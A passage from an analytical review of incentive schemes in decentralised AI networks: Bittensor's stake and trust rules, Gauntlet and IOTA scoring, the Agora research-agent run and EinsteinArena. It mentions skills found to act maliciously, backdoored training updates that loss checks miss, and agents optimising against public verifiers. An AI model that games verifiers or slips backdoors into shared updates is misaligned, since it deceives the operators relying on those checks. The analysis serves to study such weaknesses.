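More recent work tries to separate a publisher's intent from the damage a skill could do. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that a skill with harmless content can still be dangerous if it has too much authority. It cites a study in which most of 473 popular skills carried out a malicious action under at least one configuration. The researchers searched for such configurations, so the result does not show how these skills behave when a user simply installs them.

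Most of these attackers, who count as malicious in the BAR model, earn their money outside the exchange, from stolen passwords and keys, so losing credits will hardly deter them. If their skills are removed, they can register again and fill in the same template. A deposit could deter them only if it were larger than the amount they expected to steal, and few honest newcomers could afford one that large.

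## Paid training networks and shared research projects

EvoMap pays for instructions that hardly anyone tests. Other networks accept contributions that a program can measure, such as an update that should make a model better at predicting text, or a solution to a mathematical problem. Cheating should be harder on these networks, as long as the rewards depend on the measurements.

### How an honest majority could outgrow a cabal

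Bittensor pays participants in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for machine-learning work. It runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded it in 2019, and in December 2025 its tokens had a total market value of $2.7 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

*BitTensor* (Rao, Steeves and colleagues, 2021) sets out the original design. Each participant holds tokens in the network, called its *stake*, and scores the others on how much their outputs help its own model. A participant's *rank* is the total of the scores it receives, each weighted by the scorer's stake. The network regularly creates new stake and divides it according to rank. But the ledger can't check whether a score is honest, so participants can collect new stake by giving one another high scores for no work. Rao and colleagues call a group that does this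 a *cabal*.

Their solution is to multiply rank by *trust*, which depends on how much of the network's stake belongs to participants that link to an agent through their scores. The argument has four steps:

1. In their simulation, trust is 1/(1 + e^(−10(*x* − 0.5))), where *x* is the share of stake behind those links. Trust is 0.5 when *x* is one half, and changes steeply on either side.
2. Only cabal members link to other members, so *x* is the cabal's own share of the stake. For honest participants, *x* is the honest share.
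3. Each group receives new stake in proportion to its stake times its trust. If the honest group is larger, it gets more than its share.
4. This makes the honest group larger still, which raises its trust in the next round and widens the gap.

The formula gives these results for a single round:

| Cabal's share of existing stake | Cabal's share of new stake |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 5.5% |
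| 49% | 46.5% |
| 51% | 53.5% |

In the simulation, total stake grows by 10% per round. A cabal that starts with 49% has 0.012% after 100 rounds.

The argument assumes that honest participants hold more stake than the cabal. The formula favours the larger group, honest or not, so a cabal with 51% would reduce the honest group to 0.012% just as quickly. Honest stake also has to be active. Suppose honest participants own 60% of the stake, but half of that belongs to holders who never score anyone. The protocol gradually discounts that inactive stake, which would leave an active honest share of 30% against the cabal's 40%.

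The simulation also assumes that nobody outside the cabal links to it. Members that did some useful work could earn honest participants' trust and still inflate one another's scores. Collusion may also be profitable even if the cabal's share shrinks. In the first round, a 49% cabal gets only 5% less new stake than its members would have earned by working honestly. If they save more than that by not working, and sell their tokens early, they make more than they would have by working honestly.

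### Two years of stakes and rewards

Bittensor has since divided into *subnets*, each a market for one kind of work, in which *miners* do the work and *validators* score it. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) describe how the network combines the scores. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators holding at least half the stake have matched or exceeded, and lowers any higher score to that level. If validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a miner 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the network lowers the 0.9 to 0.3. Validators earn more when they agree with the consensus, so, as in peer prediction, they have a reason to copy one another instead of evaluating the work.

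Lui and Sun analysed daily records of 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. For each subnet, they calculated how closely rewards followed stake and performance, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none:

| Correlation with reward | Miners | Validators |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Performance | 0.10 to 0.30 | About 0.50 |

Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards wealth more than quality. For validators, this is partly by design, because the rules weight their rewards by stake. The result for miners is harder to interpret. A miner's own stake plays no part in the reward formula they give, so successful miners may simply be leaving their earnings staked. The study also measures miners' performance using validators' scores, so it can't show whether the best work earned the most.

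The concentration figures bear more directly on the honest-majority argument. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority. If such a subnet had 1,000 wallets, fewer than ten owners could together control a majority, and perhaps one owner could do so alone, since an owner can have several wallets. Lui and Sun do not report that any such group attacked a subnet. Some large wallets belong to validators whose stake includes other people's tokens, which those people can move elsewhere.

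Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their data, this would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But the calculation assumes that rich holders wouldn't avoid the cap by splitting their tokens among many wallets.

Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, which also builds decentralised AI. Their data end the day before an upgrade changed how the network values subnets, so the figures may no longer hold.

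### How Gauntlet scores an update

Some subnets do measure the work itself. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, the scoring system that later screened updates to Covenant-72B. The researchers first used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could take part without approval, and in each round the system averaged the updates from the 15 highest-scoring participants.

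A validator calculates the scores in several stages:

- *Quick filters.* The validator checks that an upload arrived on time and in the right format. Participants also send a small sample of their model's parameters, which shows whether their copy is up to date. Each failure reduces one part of the participant's score by a quarter.
- *Change in loss.* The validator measures the model's loss on randomly chosen text, applies a small step of the participant's update, and measures it again. A good update lowers the loss. The validator could test only five participants per round.
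- *Ratings over time.* The change in loss varies a lot from round to round, even for a participant that does nothing differently. The order of participants is more stable, so the validator ranks the five it tests and updates a long-term rating for each, much as chess ratings change after a game.
- *Distinct work.* Each participant must train on text assigned only to it. The validator checks whether the update improves the model more on this text than on other text, and keeps a running average of the results, counting +1 for yes and −1 for no. A participant that copies someone else's update should average about zero.

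The final score is the rating multiplied by that running average, so a copier earns almost nothing even if the update it copied was excellent. To set payments, the system then subtracts the lowest score in the group from each score and squares the result. This is meant to discourage people from spreading their processors over many names. If scores rose in proportion to computing power, ten processors under one name would earn ten times as much as the same processors under ten names, but if scores rose only with the square root of computing power, both arrangements would earn the same.

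Each part addresses a different kind of cheating. The gaps in the last column are partly ones that Lidin and colleagues acknowledge and partly ones that follow from the design:

| Part | Cheating it addresses | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filters | Missing, late or malformed uploads | Any worthless upload in the right format |
| Change in loss | Useless or damaging updates | Harm that doesn't raise the loss, such as a backdoor |
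| Ratings over time | A single lucky result | A participant that cheats after earning a high rating |
| Distinct work | Copying, or sending one update under several names | A copied update mixed with a little real training |
| Scaling all updates to the same size | One huge update that swamps the rest | Several harmful updates that push the same way |

Lidin and colleagues do not prove that honest work is an equilibrium. They simulated three participants and found that the ratings favoured one that trained on twice as much text and penalised one that had fallen three rounds behind, but neither of these was trying to cheat.

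The live run is better evidence that the system works in practice. The finished model scored 51.0% on a test of everyday reasoning, the same as a conventionally trained model given the same number of steps, and came within half a point of it on two other tests. During the first half of the run, it learned faster than the conventional model. Lidin and colleagues suggest that the payments led participants to process more text than the default, but they couldn't measure how much anyone processed. The comparison therefore shows how much the model learned per round, not per unit of computing power. They also don't report how many participants tried to cheat. The validator with the most stake chose which 15 updates to use.

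### From hoarding models to repeating instructions

On another Bittensor subnet, participants each trained a complete model, and the best one took the whole reward. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, report that this "winner-takes-all" rule encouraged participants to hoard their models, though they give no figures. To illustrate the incentive, suppose ten equally skilled participants compete for a prize of 100, and one finds an improvement that guarantees victory. It gets 100 if it keeps the improvement private, but can expect only 10 if it publishes the improvement and everyone adopts it, because each participant then has a one-in-ten chance of winning.

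IOTA replaced the competition with a single model divided among all participants. Each holds a few of the model's layers, processes data from the participant before it and passes the result on. Participants earn a fixed amount for each training step completed, so nobody gains when another does badly.

A validator checks the work by picking a participant at random, repeating its calculations and comparing the results. Participants don't know when a validator is checking them, so they risk being caught whenever they cheat. Each score counts towards payment only for a limited time.

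When IOTA's participants combine their updates, two of them average each piece independently, and a cheat is exposed if its result differs from its partner's. Each possible pair of participants is assigned one piece. If ten of 50 participants were cheats, about 4% of the pieces would go to two cheats, who could agree on a false result. IOTA tries to prevent this by not telling participants who else has the same piece.

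Quinque and colleagues also designed a test for damage that repetition might miss. It sends examples through the model by random routes and flags participants whose routes end with unusually high losses. In a toy simulation, each cheat raised a loss of 4.5 by 10%, and the test identified the cheats clearly. Detecting an attacker that raised the loss by only 0.01 would take about 2,000 times as many examples, and the backdoors described earlier might not raise it at all. The first release did not include this test. The team's other simulation examined how stable the scores would be but did not cover how participants might exploit them.

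IOTA prevents hoarding by giving participants no way to use improvements of their own. A validator can check work by repeating it only if everyone does the calculation in the same way, and Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that participants therefore have no freedom to improve the method. Gauntlet does reward better methods, but participants have to publish only their updates, so they can keep the methods secret.

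### Bittensor in late 2026

Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor in April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reports that Covenant AI accused Steeves of punitive actions and of keeping authority over a supposedly decentralised network. One allegation was that he had suspended token payments to its subnets. Steeves replied that he has no power to do this, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). If Covenant AI is right, participants depend on one person's goodwill as well as on an honest majority of stake.

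The network still attracted large investors after the dispute. By about September 2026, one firm had more than $200 million staked on it, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*, which relied on the firm's own announcement.

The value of the rewards is unstable too. TAO fell by 10.9% in one day in November 2026. *TAO's 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit* (Brooks, 2026) attributes the fall to a wider retreat from cryptocurrencies. If a subnet's rewards had been 10% above the cost of honest work, that fall alone would have made the work unprofitable. Any deposits or fines in the same currency would also have lost value.

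### Thirteen agents and one shared record

Agents can also share a research project instead of a training run. *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a different project from the training run of the same name mentioned earlier, describes a system for this. Agents publish results, failed experiments, ideas and checks of one another's work to a permanent record, and link each entry to the work it builds on. No central planner assigns tasks.

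In the test, 13 agents ran for nearly 12 days and made almost all of the 1,703 contributions. They had to set the parameters of a small language model using 141 other trained models but no training data. The score was the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of text, so lower was better. The agents reached 1.899, compared with 3.39 for random parameters and about 1.0 for a conventionally trained model of similar size.

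The agents reused one another's work heavily. The best result descended from 145 entries by 15 accounts, and in 115 of the 144 links in its ancestry, one account had built on another's entry. When an entry set a new record, another account usually built on it within six hours. Agents also published failures. One reported that copying parameters directly from other models had scored 4.68, worse than random, and explained why. Half an hour later, it improved to 2.52 by using the other models' predictions instead.

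The agents posted 165 checks of 95 entries, always of another account's work, and none reported a failure. But a check usually meant running the same code again, which shows that a reported score is genuine but not that the method would work on other text. In one case, the reported score and the checker's score differed by slightly more than the allowed limit, and the checker still confirmed the result. There is no record of checks that agents ran but did not post. Other accounts had reproduced only 40 of the 144 earlier entries behind the best result.

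Agora gives credit when other accounts build on an entry or confirm it, and ignores an account's links to its own work. Someone with several accounts could get around this rule, but these agents had little reason to, because the researchers launched them, gave them a common goal and paid them nothing. They were closer to the obedient participants of the BAR model than to the rational ones, so the experiment shows how well a shared record can work when incentives are not a problem.

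### Records on EinsteinArena

On EinsteinArena, the agents belong to different owners and compete for rank. The 11 records mentioned earlier came from a set of 15 problems. Bianchi and colleagues report improvements of very different sizes, including these:

| Problem | Better score | Previous record | New record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 604 |
| Prime number theorem | Higher | 0.92129 | 0.99490 |
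| Flat polynomials | Lower | 1.34093 | 1.28093 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9610 | 0.9626 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380876 | 0.380871 |
| 21 circles in a rectangle | Higher | 2.365832133 | 2.365832255 |

Several records came from the work of more than one agent. On the second autocorrelation inequality, a question about how evenly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself, one agent doubled the number of intervals used to describe the function. Others refined its solution, and another then quadrupled the intervals and set the final record.

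The verifiers are public programs, so an agent can study how they work. Bianchi and colleagues say that agents optimise aggressively against the scoring function, and that the team often had to strengthen the verifiers to exclude invalid solutions and numerical errors. The kissing number verifier needed 80-digit arithmetic because ordinary precision couldn't distinguish a valid arrangement from one with tiny overlaps. The researchers do not say how many invalid solutions had been accepted, or whether agents had exploited any flaw on purpose.

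Some verifiers are stronger than others. The final kissing number arrangement is exact, so anyone can confirm it. The prime number problem requires a condition to hold for every number from 1 upwards, but its verifier tests ten million random points and could miss a rare violation.

To take first place, an agent must beat the leader by a minimum amount, which differs by problem. Without this minimum, a competitor could download the best solution, change the last decimal place and claim the top rank.

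### What reliable checking leaves unsolved

An accurate verifier that takes little compute to run removes most of the problems with fakes. If it never makes mistakes, every fake fails, so fines are unnecessary and registering under many names doesn't help cheaters. The operator also doesn't need to know who contributed a valid arrangement of 594 spheres.

But somebody has to make the verifier. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains a set of unsolved mathematical problems with programs that check the answers. According to *FrontierMath*, the problems take a lot of work to create, and Epoch AI charges for access to the verifiers to help fund more. Each solution also uses up a problem. Many agents benefit from good verifiers, but few have a reason to provide them.

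Even with a perfect verifier, agents get credit only for the finished result. EinsteinArena's leaderboard shows each agent's best score, not whose ideas the agent used. Bianchi and colleagues had to reconstruct who built on whom from how similar the solutions were, using a similarity cut-off they chose by hand. Agora's links are a better record, but they depend on agents declaring their sources. Four early milestones in the Agora run, including the first big improvement, were forerunners of the best result, but no chain of links connects them to it.

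Agents have more reason to keep their work secret when shared work is poorly credited, and public verifiers make secrecy easier. An agent on EinsteinArena can test a solution on its own machine, see how far ahead of the leader it is, and wait to submit it. It loses nothing by waiting unless a rival catches up. Some agents shared useful partial work on the discussion board anyway, but we can't tell from the board how much others held back.

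Agents can also waste effort on the same idea. In the Agora run, different accounts reported identical scores in 523 pairs of entries, three-quarters of them within an hour of each other. Some were deliberate repeats or different methods with the same result. But by the sixth day, more than a third of all activity belonged to one group of similar ideas. The researchers then gave agents a summary of neglected ideas and told eight of them to consult it. Within hours, one of the eight had made progress with a part of the model that the leading results had ignored.

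Agents may also adapt to the quirks of a fixed test. Agora's agents scored 1,124 attempts on the same 200 texts. The first 18 attempts achieved about 98% of the total improvement, and the rest lowered the score by only another 0.03. Chance could contribute to such small gains. If 1,000 changes had no real effect but each moved the score on these texts up or down by about 0.001, the best would appear to improve it by about 0.003. The last record in the run improved the score by 0.0000003, far less than the difference in score between two types of processor.

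*MAGNET* (Kim and Park, 2026) warns of this danger in its own plan for a network of research agents and recommends keeping a separate test for the final result. Agora's researchers report no such test. Gauntlet reduces the problem by choosing new random text for each evaluation. On EinsteinArena, a better score on the kissing number is the goal itself, so agents can overfit only to flaws in the verifier.

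### No control groups, and operators as authors

None of these studies compared a network with an otherwise identical group of agents that couldn't share. Zhang and colleagues say that measuring Agora's effect on discovery would require such a comparison, for example with 13 isolated agents running for the same time on the same hardware. EinsteinArena's results beat those of earlier systems, but its agents could start from published solutions and may have used newer models. SimpleTES, a separate AI system, has since improved on the site's record for the Erdős problem with a score of 0.380868, so sharing on a public site is not always necessary for such results.

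Changes made during a run are also hard to interpret. In the Agora run, the new summary and the new instructions arrived on the same day, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate their effects. If they had given the instructions to only four of the eight agents, chosen at random, they would have had a rough comparison.

Participants in the open networks chose to join. People who expected to lose money on Bittensor presumably stayed away, and those who did lose money could leave, so the remaining participants are weak evidence of how a typical agent would respond to the same rewards. On EinsteinArena, agents' owners don't have to identify themselves, so several agents that appear to cooperate could belong to one person. The site also doesn't store rejected submissions, which would be some of the best evidence of attempted cheating.

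Most of the evidence comes from people with an interest in the result. Templar AI, which ran the 1.2-billion-parameter training run, employed most of the Gauntlet researchers, and Steeves was a co-author. The IOTA paper comes from Macrocosmos, which built the system. Bianchi and colleagues run EinsteinArena and used agents themselves to extend the kissing number record. These researchers disclose many weaknesses, and outsiders can check some of their claims, such as the sphere arrangement. It is much harder to check how many participants cheated without being caught, or what the same agents would have achieved alone.
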